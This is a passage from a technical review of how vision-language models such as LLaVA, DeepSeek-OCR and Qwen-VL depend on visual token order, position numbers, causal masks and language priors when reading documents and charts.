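The TC version compresses the tokens further. It also transcribes tables, captions and footnotes where they occur on the page instead of at the end, which NVIDIA credits for its better reading order. Nemotron Parse shows that a model can leave out position embeddings and still read accurately. Its lead over much larger general models isn't evidence that leaving them out helps, because it is a specialist trained on millions of document pages.

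The strips alone cannot explain this accuracy. A strip may contain a few letters in the right order, but a line across the full page spans about 25 strips, and the decoder must still put those in order. It also writes the coordinates of every text block. Since the order of the tokens cannot affect its output, it must get both the reading order and the coordinates from what the tokens contain.

NVIDIA says it dropped the position embeddings because visual tokens already carry the layout of the page and a causal mask provides position cues by itself. In this model, the mask applies only among text tokens, because every text token can attend to the entire image. The mask can help the decoder track how much it has written, but it provides no information about where anything is on the page.

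NVIDIA released a successor, Nemotron Parse 2.0, in August 2026. It also has a vision encoder and a ten-block mBART decoder, but its model card does not mention position embeddings.

### How much position survives the encoder

Nemotron Parse shows that visual tokens can carry enough position information for reading, but LLaVA's tokens may carry less. An encoder trained together with a decoder that gets no information about the order of the image tokens has to preserve position in its outputs. LLaVA's image encoder, CLIP, was trained only to match pictures with captions, which seldom depends on exact coordinates.

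Researchers can measure how much position information survives with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* used probes to find which of three positions a coloured square occupied. In Gemma-3-4b, whose SigLIP encoder adds a learned embedding for each position, a probe on the encoder's input already scored 100% on colour combinations it had not seen in training. On background patches, the probe gave the square's position a probability of 0.90 in the square's own column and 0.20 elsewhere. The researchers found the same column pattern at the output of the encoder and projector, so some position information reaches the decoder.

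However, three positions give only a coarse location. Identifying one patch in a 24 by 24 grid takes log₂ 576 ≈ 9.2 bits, while a three-way label gives at most 1.6. If the labels stood for the left, middle and right thirds of LLaVA-1.5's image, eight neighbouring columns would share each label. A decoder could use such labels to link a value to the correct side of a chart, but not to order the pieces of a word. This coarse position information might explain why models keep about half or more of their chart scores when their image tokens are shuffled.

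*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, trained separately for each layer on 50,000 photographs, to predict the row and column of each image token. In both of the vision encoders examined, position was easy to recover in the early layers but had largely vanished by the last ones. Inside the language model, probe accuracy started low, then rose quickly to a peak around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B.

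This is the best evidence against the view as an account of LLaVA. If the tokens reach the decoder with little exact position information and its layers restore it, that information probably comes from the order of the tokens. The projector's output still marked the four corners of the image clearly, and the researchers think this is enough for the language model to infer roughly where each row ends. The decoder can then use the row length to convert a token's place in the sequence into a row and a column. If the tokens were shuffled, the same conversion would give most of them the wrong position.

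Linear probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so a low score does not prove that position is absent. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) tested CLIP's patch tokens differently, by using them to match images with text without a language model. Averaging the tokens discards their order, so the researchers applied RoPE to them first. This significantly raised accuracy on pairs in three sets of test questions, though accuracy on individual items hardly improved. The gain on pairs also suggests that CLIP's tokens did not already hold position in an easily usable form, since adding it again should then have made little difference.

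In some multimodal models, the language model has access to earlier encoder layers. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.2 11B joins the outputs of encoder layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31 with the final output for each patch, and the language model receives the result through cross-attention. The localization study found position easiest to recover from the early layers, so this model's image features may contain more positional information than LLaVA's. If no positions are added to the cross-attention keys, shuffling the image tokens would not change this general-purpose model's answers.

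How position gets into the tokens also depends on the encoder. Li and colleagues, who mapped LLaVA-1.5's position embeddings, note that the encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL use a two-dimensional form of RoPE, while the other models they studied add a learned embedding. With a learned embedding, two patches differ even on a blank page. RoPE affects only the attention weights, and on a blank page all the value vectors are identical, so changing the weights doesn't change their weighted average. An encoder with RoPE alone would turn every patch of a blank page into the same token. It can store position only where the page has content, by mixing information about each patch's surroundings into its token. Printed text has plenty of content, but two identical table cells with identical surroundings could be hard to tell apart.

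A model may not use position information even when a probe can recover it. Santillana (2026) describes a similar failure with characters in *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, a paper on a small model for cybersecurity screenshots. Encoding a screenshot in 2 by 2 tiles raised the share of characters a probe could identify from 60.8% to 86.0% in one type of text field and from 62.4% to 79.2% in another. The full model, trained on the tiled images, still read neither field correctly, and the number of fields it passed fell from two out of nine to one.

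### One position number for a whole image

Several designers have relied on the encoder's position information instead of giving each visual token its own position number in the decoder. *CogVLM* (2023) gives all visual tokens of an image the same position number in the language model's RoPE because, it argues, the tokens already contain their positions. *MouSi* (2024) likewise calls a separate number for each visual token redundant. To use fewer position numbers, it considers three alternatives: one number for the whole image, one for each row, and one for each row together with a learned embedding for each column.

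If every visual token has position number p, a text token at position p_t gives visual token j the score

$$
s_{tj} = \frac{q_t^{\top} R(p - p_t)\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.
$$

The rotation is the same for every visual token j, so only differences in content can make the text token attend more to one visual token than to another. A shared position number also puts the whole image at one distance from the question, which removes the bias towards nearby tokens that *ID-Align* (2025) describes in RoPE.

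CogVLM's text-reading scores would be weak evidence on their own because the model also gives image features their own weights in every layer. The fair comparison is with an otherwise identical model that numbers each visual token separately. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) places the image tokens on a ring so that every text token is equally far from all of them, but it deliberately keeps the tokens at different points on the ring. It also alternates this scheme with M-RoPE from layer to layer to retain the local grid. Its designers evidently did not consider the encoder's position information sufficient.

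A decoder that gives all visual tokens the same position number can still be sensitive to their order if a causal mask applies among them. Suppose the first visual token has a feature that no other token has, and each token attends equally to itself and all earlier visual tokens. The second token then receives half of that feature, the third receives a third, and the i-th receives 1/i. A later layer can compute i from this fraction. Shuffling the tokens would change these fractions, so a model like CogVLM could still depend on token order, whereas cross-attention rules this out. The same applies to a decoder that has visual tokens in its sequence but no position numbers.

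Every fourth decoder layer in Santillana's model has no position encoding, so the model offered a way to test how much the position numbers matter. A variant with RoPE in all layers passed one more of the nine fields. Santillana treats the question as open because all variants scored near the minimum and the changed architecture did not fit the pretrained weights.

### Training on altered orders

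Nemotron Parse never had an ordered sequence to learn from, while LLaVA's decoder had nothing else. The success of one is therefore compatible with the collapse of the other, and it cannot show what a trained LLaVA does. A simple model explains why training would favour the sequence even if the tokens contained good coordinates. Let the decoder estimate a token's place from its slot s and from a coordinate c in its content:

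$$
\hat{x} = w\,s + (1 - w)\,c.
$$

In training, the slot is always right, while c has random error with variance σ². The average squared error of the estimate is (1 − w)²σ², which is smallest at w = 1, so the decoder learns to rely on the slot alone, however accurate c is. After a token shuffle, the slot is off by about 190 places on average, while c is as accurate as before. A real decoder can combine the two in many ways, but training still favors the slot.

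Training with random orders removes this incentive, because the slot is no longer informative. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) did this with a model that answers questions about rooms filmed from several angles. It added an encoding of each token's location in the room, so the tokens certainly contained position. One condition used a new random order at every pass through the model, and so during training too. The paper compared two sets of tokens, all patches from 32 camera views and a selection of 4,096 points. The scores in the table are averages over five training runs, with an earlier model's level set to 100.

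| Tokens and their order | All tasks | Locating objects | Describing objects | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches, patch order | 101.1 | 102.8 | 98.8 | 100.3 |
| All patches, random | 97.0 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Points, grouped by object | 100.5 | 101.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Points, patch order | 98.9 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Points, random | 94.3 | 97.5 | 84.9 | 96.2 |

With all patches, random order lowered the score by 4%. This is much less than the chart losses of 38 to 48%, but the tasks involved objects and rooms, where shuffling does limited damage anyway. If position inside the tokens were all that mattered, a model trained on random orders should have lost nothing. It did lose some accuracy, possibly because the decoder came from a video model pretrained on ordered frames, and a single pass through the new training data may not have been enough for it to adapt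 to random order.

The results for points suggest another reason. Grouping tokens by object worked better than patch order, especially for descriptions, even though the tokens had the same coordinates both times. Order can evidently help just by putting related tokens next to each other. The pieces of a word are related too, so a model trained to read shuffled pages might also do somewhat worse than one trained in raster order.

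Truong, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Directed-Tokens*, used shuffled images in training to improve LLaVA-1.5. They sometimes rearranged an image's 14-pixel patches before the vision encoder and gave the model a description of the original image. The model had to identify the rearrangement from a fixed list of 10,000. A special token at the end of the sequence collected the information for this prediction. They also trained the model to restore the word order of scrambled descriptions, and added a loss term that strengthened the attention between image and answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's TextVQA score on unshuffled images rose by five points.

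| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | TextVQA |
|---|---|
| Standard | 58.2 |
| Extra loss term only | 60.2 |
| Image reordering in pretraining | 60.3 |
| Image and text reordering in pretraining | 61.3 |
| Same, with image reordering in fine-tuning | 62.3 |
| Same, with the extra loss term | 63.2 |

Without the extra loss, the reordering exercises account for 4.1 of the five points. But another comparison casts doubt on how much of this gain comes from learning the layout of images. When Truong and colleagues moved the special token to the beginning of the sequence, where the causal mask prevents it from attending to the image and so from identifying the rearrangement, the TextVQA score fell only to 61.4. At most 1.8 points therefore depend on the token's access to the image.

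The exercise is also much easier than recovering an arbitrary order. Identifying one of 10,000 rearrangements takes 13.3 bits, while identifying one of all 576! possible orders would take about 4,457. Because this is a patch shuffle, the model has to infer the original layout from the content of the patches and the description, so its success does not show that tokens from an intact image contain information about their original positions. The published benchmark scores don't show whether the model reads shuffled text any better, because they are for images in their normal order.

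A direct test would be to freeze the vision encoder and projector of a model that reads documents well, then fine-tune the decoder with a new random order of visual tokens for every page. Without freezing, the encoder could learn to put more positional information into its outputs. The position numbers given to the decoder would also have to follow each new order, so that they did not reveal the original coordinates. A second copy, fine-tuned for equally long in raster order, would serve as the control. If the first copy came close to the second on DocVQA, the tokens must have already contained the layout, and the loss after an ordinary shuffle would be largely due to the decoder's learned reliance on the usual order. If the first copy stayed far behind even after long training, the likelier explanation would be that the encoder's outputs lack the exact positions that reading requires.

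## The view that shuffling removes language context rather than sight

Some of the text that a model transcribes correctly may come partly from its language prior. The decoder is a language model that assigns higher probabilities to some continuations than to others, so when it can identify only part of a word, it can use this prior to fill in the rest. On this view, shuffling the image tokens hurts transcription because it disrupts the context that the decoder uses to predict text, even if the decoder still recognises each fragment.

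The two contributions can be written as a sum. Let w be the next piece of text and c the prompt together with the text written so far. Then

$$
\log p(w \mid \text{image}, c) = \log p(w \mid c) + \log \frac{p(w \mid \text{image}, c)}{p(w \mid c)}.
$$

The first term on the right is the language prior. The second is what the image adds, which *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) calls the image gain. On the receipt, the prior strongly favours X after "TA" on a line below a total, so the model can identify the X even if it is smudged. The prior does not strongly favour 8 as the amount of tax, so nearly all of the evidence for the 8 has to come from the image.

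If shuffled tokens lead the decoder to write "TAL TA 8", that jumble becomes the context c for the next piece and is of very little use in predicting it. The decoder should still read fragments that were clear in the image but lose those it could identify only with context.

### Shuffled tokens and shuffled print

The experiments on the language prior scramble the words or letters printed on the page. This is a different intervention from a token shuffle:

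| Intervention | Page that the encoder processes | Tokens in the decoder | Correct transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token shuffle | TOTAL 48 / TAX 8 | Out of order | TOTAL 48, TAX 8 |
| Words shuffled in print | 8 TAX / 48 TOTAL | Raster order | 8 TAX, 48 TOTAL |
| Letters shuffled in print | LATTO 48 / XAT 8 | Raster order | LATTO 48, XAT 8 |

When the text printed in an image is scrambled, the visual tokens stay in their usual places but the text no longer makes sense. A model that only read characters would be just as accurate, because the scrambled text is the correct answer. A drop in accuracy therefore shows how much a model depends on familiar language, but it is not direct evidence about token order.

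### Pages of random strings

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, the January 2026 study of DeepSeek-OCR, reports the most dramatic result. The study altered the text of 112 English pages in several ways and rendered each version as an image. DeepSeek-OCR's Tiny, Small and Base modes turn a page into 64, 100 and 256 visual tokens respectively. The table gives transcription precision in per cent.

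| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Key words replaced by absurd ones | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random strings of 2 to 10 letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The paper's headline drop in accuracy, from about 90% to 20%, applies only to Tiny mode. Base mode was still 61.7% accurate on the same random strings, and absurd words lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

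Individual errors look like guesses. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", and "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", as "expected". It transcribed the random string "EYuoV" as "E'vuol", which is also not a word.

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* also compares 13 systems, although two are DeepSeek-OCR's own Tiny and Small modes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 98.1% on natural text to 46.9% on random strings, and the 72-billion-parameter version fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. MonkeyOCR-3B, a document model, did better on random strings, at 80.0%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline that locates and recognises text in separate steps, fell only 4.9 points, to 89.5%. MinerU, another pipeline, failed on both natural and random pages because it mistook the whole page for a single block of text.

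PaddleOCR's score shows that the random strings were legible at the resolution it used, but they may not have been legible after Tiny mode shrank the page to 512 pixels. Some of Tiny mode's collapse may therefore come from lost detail, which the language prior compensates for on natural pages. The comparison is fairer to Qwen2.5-VL, which can use many more visual tokens.

### Context matters most when visual tokens are scarce

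Random strings remove familiar words as well as familiar sentences. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested sentence context separately in *ZeroSense*. They took 1,478 document images with a known position for every word and swapped the images of words of similar size. Each word's appearance was unchanged, and the page looked much the same. They made five random versions of each page and ran DeepSeek-OCR on them at four resolutions, which varied the number of text tokens per visual token.

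| Text tokens per visual token | Precision, original page | Precision, words swapped | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0 |
| 7.5 | 95.6% | 92.5% | 3.1 |
| 12.5 | 88.0% | 77.6% | 10.4 |
| 17.5 | 70.5% | 51.9% | 18.6 |

DeepSeek-OCR read words just as accurately in a meaningless order as in a normal one when it had enough visual tokens. Sentence context began to help only as each visual token had to represent more text.

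This pattern makes the guessing view less plausible for charts. LLaVA-NeXT can use up to 2,880 visual tokens on one image, far more than the number of text tokens in a typical chart. If the pattern in DeepSeek-OCR also held for LLaVA-NeXT, context would contribute almost nothing. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek-OCR's encoder, unlike LLaVA-NeXT's CLIP encoder, was built for dense text, so a LLaVA-NeXT token may preserve much less of the text it covers.

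Having too few visual tokens also causes errors unrelated to language. In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built pages from blocks of text joined in random order and gradually increased the number of characters. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed pages with little text almost without error. On denser pages the errors fluctuated widely, and beyond a certain length transcription collapsed. In the middle range, moving the page by a few pixels reduced the edit distance of nearly every bad transcription to below 0.05, but no shift did this for the densest pages. The shift changes which letters straddle the border between two patches, so the errors in the middle range came from split letters.

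To check whether the letters had become too small, Zhuang and colleagues pasted short and long texts onto canvases of the same size, with letters of equal size. The short texts were still much more readable, and the researchers conclude that the visual tokens had run out of capacity. However, their blocks contain ordinary prose, so the language prior could still help within a block. The near-perfect scores on light pages therefore do not prove that the model read them without that help.

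### Word order and spelling

Karamolegkou and colleagues scrambled words and letters separately, in Ancient Greek and Arabic, and compared five multimodal models with two traditional recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract. In the random condition, they either shuffled all the words in each sentence or redistributed all the letters among the words, keeping word lengths the same. The table shows the median rise in character error, in percentage points, from clean text to the most disruptive condition.

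| What changed | Multimodal models | Traditional recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Word order, Greek | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Word order, Arabic | 0.0 to 1.7 | −0.4 to 0.0 |
| Letters, Greek | 12.6 to 42.5 | 2.8 to 6.1 |
| Letters, Arabic | 10.6 to 26.2 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Word order made little difference, but scrambled letters hurt every multimodal model more than either recogniser, in both languages. If these models guess, they rely mainly on the spelling of words and much less on the surrounding sentence.

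Another condition reverses the words of a paragraph or the letters within each word. This resembles reversing the visual tokens, but the decoder receives the tokens in raster order and must transcribe the reversed text as printed. Karamolegkou and colleagues plot the Greek results for this condition without listing the values. Even exact values would not predict how a model handles normal print when the decoder receives its visual tokens in reverse order.

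Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MinerU-Diffusion*, report a stronger effect of word order. They shuffled a growing share of the words on the 112 English pages that the DeepSeek-OCR study also used, then rendered the pages again. Ordinary decoders, which write one token at a time, got sharply worse as the share increased, while the performance of the team's own model stayed nearly constant. That model uses a diffusion decoder, which starts from a block of 32 blanks and fills in several at a time over repeated passes.

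They attribute the difference to how the decoder writes, arguing that writing from left to right encourages a model to rely on language. The result is hard to weigh because they show it only as a graph and are testing their own model. A diffusion decoder can also use linguistic context, since it fills each blank with access to all the earlier blocks and to the words already placed on both sides within the current one. Comparing their model only with MinerU2.5, which supplied the training data and most of the design, would come closer to isolating the decoder's effect.

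The sharp decline also seems to conflict with the small effects in Greek and Arabic and with Gao and colleagues' finding of no drop at 2.5 text tokens per visual token. Differences in the number of visual tokens available could explain this, since DeepSeek-OCR can lose no points or nearly 19 on the same shuffled page, depending on resolution.

### Guesses and unfamiliar strings

A drop in performance on scrambled letters has at least two possible causes. The decoder may replace the printed text with a likelier word, or unfamiliar strings may be harder for it to read and write even when it doesn't favor any particular word. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that the second could explain their results.

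The distinction affects how much of the loss can be attributed to the model no longer being able to guess words from context. Besides swapping words, Gao and colleagues filled pages with words to which a language model assigned a probability below 1 in 100,000 in their context. At 7.5 text tokens per visual token, DeepSeek-OCR's precision was 95.5% on the natural pages and 71.7% on these. They attribute the entire 23.8-point difference to the language prior. Yet swapping real words at the same ratio lowered precision by only 3.1 points, on a different set of pages. Much of the larger loss may come from the rarity of the inserted words, which would make them harder to read in any context.

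Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, sorted the errors by kind. (They are a different group from Lee, Ko and colleagues, who ran the token shuffle on charts.) They rendered 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters while keeping the letters fully legible, and tested 15 systems. In English, the largest rise in word error was 6.9 points, in InternVL3.5-4B. Word error rose by at most 0.2 points in Gemini-3-Flash, about the same as in traditional OCR.

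In English, Qwen3-VL-4B misread 3.95% of the words whose inner letters had been scrambled, but only 1.77% of the random strings that replaced words. This is consistent with a prior that biases the output towards known words, since a random string doesn't resemble any.

Still, the systems rarely rewrote a scrambled word as the original. olmOCR-2-7B, the system most prone to doing so, misread 4.8% of the scrambled words, and 59% of those errors restored the original word, so it rewrote just under 3% of the scrambled words. The 59% is a share of the errors, although the paper's text at one point treats such figures as shares of all the altered words.

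In a closer test, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it:

| Highlighted word | Read exactly | Rewritten as the original word | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.4% | – | 3.6% |
| Inner letters scrambled | 69.2% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 62.8% | 6.0% | 31.2% |
| Random letters | 76.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% |

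The model scored 20 points lower on random strings, although it never rewrote one. Most of its wrong answers were within two edits of the printed string. Two explanations remain. The language prior may normally help the model tell apart similar letters, such as l and I, but be no help with a random string. Or the decoder may be poor at writing unusual sequences even when the model has recognised every letter.

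Nearly all the rewriting happened in words of four to seven letters, and none in words of eight or more. It also happened almost only when the model's last-layer activations stayed close to those for the unaltered word. Lee, Ak and colleagues present this similarity as the condition that triggers rewriting. But the last layer leads directly to the output, so a model about to write the original word will have similar activations there whatever the cause, and the similarity explains little about why rewriting happens.

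Scrambling some words on a page also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unchanged words, from 0.40% to 2.93%, compared with a rise from 0.40% to 0.57% in Tesseract. The unchanged words and their tokens were normal and only their surroundings differed, so this is good evidence that context plays some part in reading, though the effect is small in absolute terms.

Karamolegkou and colleagues measured the image gain for individual errors in the Greek scans. When olmOCR-2-7B wrote a wrong word, the median gain was 0.17. Assuming natural logarithms, the image raised the probability of that word by a factor of only about 1.2, so the model would have assigned it nearly the same probability without the page. Errors in accents and similar marks had a median gain of 1.40, a factor of about 4. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with median gains of 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for accent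 errors. A wrong but fluent word can therefore come from the language prior in one model and from misreading the image in another.

### Predictions for a token shuffle

A simple model makes the guessing view testable. Suppose a decoder recognises a fragment of text from the image with probability r and otherwise guesses it from context with probability g. Its accuracy is

$$
A = r + (1 - r)\,g.
$$

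If a token shuffle destroys the context but leaves recognition intact, g drops to zero and the score falls by (1 − r)g, where g is the value before the shuffle. Random strings offer no context, so the score on them should not change.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 46.9% on random strings and 98.1% on natural text. If the first score is taken as r, the second implies a g of 0.96. Shuffling the tokens should then lower the model's score on prose to about 47% and leave its score on random strings unchanged. This g is suspiciously high, since few people could fill in 96% of the gaps in a text with half its pieces missing. The model probably recognizes natural text better than random strings, in which case the predicted loss on prose is smaller.

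The test needs a measure that ignores order, such as the number of text fragments the model recovers. If shuffling hurts reading by removing the context the model uses to guess words, this number should fall sharply for prose and hardly at all for random strings. If the model instead uses the token sequence as its reading order, the number should fall little for either.

The language prior could also help the decoder rejoin pieces such as TO and TAL after a shuffle, but it cannot help with the two halves of a random string. Prose might then keep more of its correct order than random strings do, which is the opposite of what the guessing view predicts for recognition.

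Charts are the closest thing to a test of this view so far. Context rarely reveals the value of a particular bar, so if shuffling removes context rather than sight, it should barely affect how well a model reads that value. But LLaVA-NeXT lost nearly half of its ChartQA score when its image tokens were shuffled. Lost context is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the chart losses. It may still explain some of them, since charts include country names that a model can complete from a few letters and axis labels that rise in regular steps.

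The same loss does not show that the numbers became unreadable, because most chart questions also require pairing a label with a value. Asking a model to list every number in a chart, with and without a token shuffle, would test recognition separately from pairing. The study of DeepSeek-OCR also does not settle how far the language prior extends to such material, because it did not test formulas, code or dense tables.

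A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that shuffles the visual tokens of natural and random text on otherwise identical pages. Such an experiment would need four conditions: natural and random text, each with its tokens in raster order and shuffled. Qwen2.5-VL-72B would be a reasonable choice because it reads 57% of random strings, which is high enough for a drop to be measurable on both kinds of page. Each shuffled token would need the position number of its new place. Because the unshuffled scores for the two kinds of text differ so much, it would be fairer to compare the share of each score that remains after shuffling than the number of points lost.

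## Which part of order matters: sequence, causal mask or position numbers

Shuffling the visual tokens in a model such as LLaVA-NeXT changes both which tokens can attend to which and the distances between them. On the receipt from the first section, shuffling the tokens into TAL, TA, 8, TO, 48, X reverses the direction of attention in 6 of the 15 pairs, including TO and TAL, and changes the distance in all 15. An image of 576 tokens has 165,600 pairs, and a random shuffle reverses about half of them.

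Lee and colleagues made both changes together when they shuffled tokens on ChartQA, so their scores cannot show which one did the damage.

### When reordering changes nothing

In one case, reordering the visual tokens has no effect at all. Suppose that every visual token can attend to every other, and that each token keeps its position number when it moves. Let V be the set of visual tokens, and let i and j stand for particular tokens, wherever they are in the sequence. In each layer, token i then takes in from the image

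$$
u_i = \sum_{j \in V} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^{\top} R(p_j - p_i)\, k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i^{\top} R(p_m - p_i)\, k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)},
$$

where m runs over the visual tokens and any text before the image. No part of this formula depends on the order of the visual tokens:

1. The sum covers all visual tokens, so moving them changes only the order in which the terms are added.
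2. Each token keeps its number, so every difference p_j − p_i stays the same, and so does every attention weight.
3. Token i therefore takes in the same u_i as before. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the next layer starts from the same vectors in different slots, and the argument repeats.
4. The question and answer come after the image. They attend to all the visual tokens at the same distances as before, so the model gives the same answer, up to rounding.

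A causal mask breaks the first step, because the sum then covers only the tokens in earlier slots. Renumbering the tokens breaks the second step. A layer that limits attention to nearby slots would also break the argument.

Reordering the visual tokens should therefore not affect a model with M-RoPE and full attention among those tokens, provided that each token keeps its row and column numbers. The same applies to ordinary RoPE if each token keeps its single position number. If all visual tokens share one position number, as in CogVLM, even an ordinary shuffle that renumbers the tokens would have no effect under full attention, because every token would get the same number again.

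### A two-by-two design

These conditions suggest an experiment with four cells. The mask among visual tokens is either causal or bidirectional, which lets them all attend to one another. When the tokens move, they either keep their position numbers or get new ones for their new slots. A causal mask with new numbers is the ordinary token shuffle. A causal mask with the old numbers isolates the effect of the mask, and a bidirectional mask with new numbers isolates the effect of the distances between position numbers. A bidirectional mask with the old numbers is a check on the code, since any substantial change in the results would mean that the experiment did something other than reorder the tokens.

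The explanations of the reading loss predict different patterns:

| How the decoder uses order | Causal, old numbers | Causal, new numbers | Bidirectional, old numbers | Bidirectional, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores order | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| It uses the mask, because long vectors suppress position numbers | Loss | Similar loss | No loss | Little loss |
| It finds the next token by distance | Little loss | Large loss | No loss | Large loss |
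| It finds the next token by content | Partial loss | Large loss | No loss | Large loss |

The measured losses on charts rule out the first row for LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. The second row follows from Qi and colleagues' argument that long visual vectors weaken RoPE. If they are right, assigning new position numbers should do little harm, so the chart losses would have to come from the causal mask.

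The last row refers to the search by content described earlier, which depends on attention among the visual tokens. With a causal mask and the old position numbers, TAL can still find TO at a distance of one, but only if TO comes earlier in the shuffled sequence. That is true half of the time, so about half of these links would survive.

The view that the tokens already contain position information predicts no loss in any cell if the decoder uses that information. If the decoder has instead learned to rely on position numbers, this view makes the same prediction as the distance view, and only retraining on random orders could separate the two views. The language-context view does not predict which cells will show a loss, only that any loss will be larger for prose than for random strings.

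The design requires a second model trained with a bidirectional mask, because a decoder trained with a causal mask has never processed visual tokens that attend to later ones. Keeping a causal model's tokens in raster order and shuffling only their position numbers takes less compute.

Lee and colleagues' chart scores come from tests with a causal mask and new position numbers. Cui and colleagues kept the old position numbers when they reversed rows under a causal mask. The reversals had little effect, but Cui and colleagues did not test reading.

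### Reordering a second copy of the image

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, compared a causal and a bidirectional model. They gave each model the image and the question, then both again. Under a causal mask, every visual token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so repetition gives the decoder a complete view of the image without any change to the model. To test whether the order of the second copy matters, they reversed or shuffled it.

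According to the models' code, Qwen3-VL-8B uses a causal mask among visual tokens, while Gemma-3-27B lets the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions. The table gives group accuracy, which counts a group of four image–text pairs as correct only if the model gets all four right.

| Order of the second copy | Winoground, Qwen3-VL | Winoground, Gemma-3 | NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL | NaturalBench, Gemma-3 |
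|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster | 0.403 | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.255 |
| Reversed | 0.410 | 0.298 | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| Random | 0.403 | 0.312 | 0.380 | 0.249 |

Abhinandan and colleagues predicted that reversal would help the causal model slightly and do nothing for the bidirectional one. They regard the Winoground scores as confirmation, but the evidence is thin. Winoground has 400 groups, so with reversal Qwen3-VL gained about three groups and Gemma-3 lost about eight. On NaturalBench, which is nearly five times larger, reversal made no difference to Qwen3-VL. The researchers also treat Qwen3-VL's gain of 0.006 with random order as noise, although it is almost as large as the 0.007 gain from reversal.

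Pure reordering is also unlikely to explain Gemma-3's drop in score. If each token had kept its position number, the score should have stayed the same apart from rounding, which might flip a few close answers but probably wouldn't cause a net loss of eight groups. The method reverses the second copy's "patch order and positional indices", but this description leaves unclear whether each number moved with its token. If the numbers did not move with their tokens, the Gemma-3 result belongs in the cell with a bidirectional mask and new numbers.

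Even a clear result would reveal little about reading. The first copy stays in raster order, so a model could read any text there without using the second. The benchmarks don't test reading either. NaturalBench and POPE contain questions about the contents of photographs. Winoground tests whether a model can match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, so the word order that matters is in the prompt rather than the image.

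The gain from a second copy of the image might indicate how much the causal mask hurts performance, but the two benchmarks give opposite results. On NaturalBench, adding the second image to a prompt that already repeated the question raised Qwen3-VL's score by 0.024 and that of Gemma-3, the bidirectional model, by only 0.003, as expected if repetition makes up for the mask. On Winoground, Gemma-3 gained more, 0.065 compared with 0.028 for Qwen3-VL.

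In the same experiments, placing the question before the image lowered Qwen3-VL's NaturalBench score from 0.351 to 0.270, which Abhinandan and colleagues attribute to the distance between question and answer. An image took up about 2,305 tokens, but under M-RoPE a square image of that size advances the position count by only about 48. Adding 120 padding tokens after the question increased the distance in position numbers by more than the image did, yet the score barely changed, from 0.270 to 0.266. The drop from placing the question first therefore probably has more to do with the many tokens in between, or the unfamiliar order of the prompt, than with position numbers.

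### Removing the mask among visual tokens

If a model relied on the causal mask to follow a line of print, training it without the mask should make it worse at reading. Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA-style models with either a causal or a bidirectional mask among the visual tokens. Both versions had separate query, key and value weights for visual tokens, so they differed only in the mask. Each cell gives the causal result first, then the bidirectional one.

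| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B decoder | Qwen2.5-7B decoder |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 20.2 → 22.8 | 23.5 → 24.8 |
| DocVQA | 26.8 → 27.7 | 28.5 → 30.7 |
| InfoVQA | 23.5 → 23.9 | 25.5 → 26.7 |
| OCRBench | 35.6 → 37.3 | 37.7 → 38.9 |
| TextVQA | 45.9 → 47.5 | 49.4 → 50.6 |
| Average of the five | 30.4 → 31.8 | 32.9 → 34.3 |
| General benchmarks | 66.4 → 66.8 | 69.3 → 70.0 |

Reading scores improved on every benchmark, and by more than the general scores did. The gain was smaller (0.4 points for the 3B model and 1.0 for the 7B model) in versions that also received features from several layers of the vision encoder. With or without those features, the models did not need the mask to put text in order. But they read documents poorly, so the result may not extend to a model that scores above 90 on DocVQA.

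*From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) made the same comparison in LLaVA-1.5-7B with three vision encoders. On TextVQA, the bidirectional mask made almost no difference with CLIP (46.9 to 47.0) but helped with SigLIP (50.2 to 53.6). With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, the model could hardly read under either mask (14.0 and 13.7).

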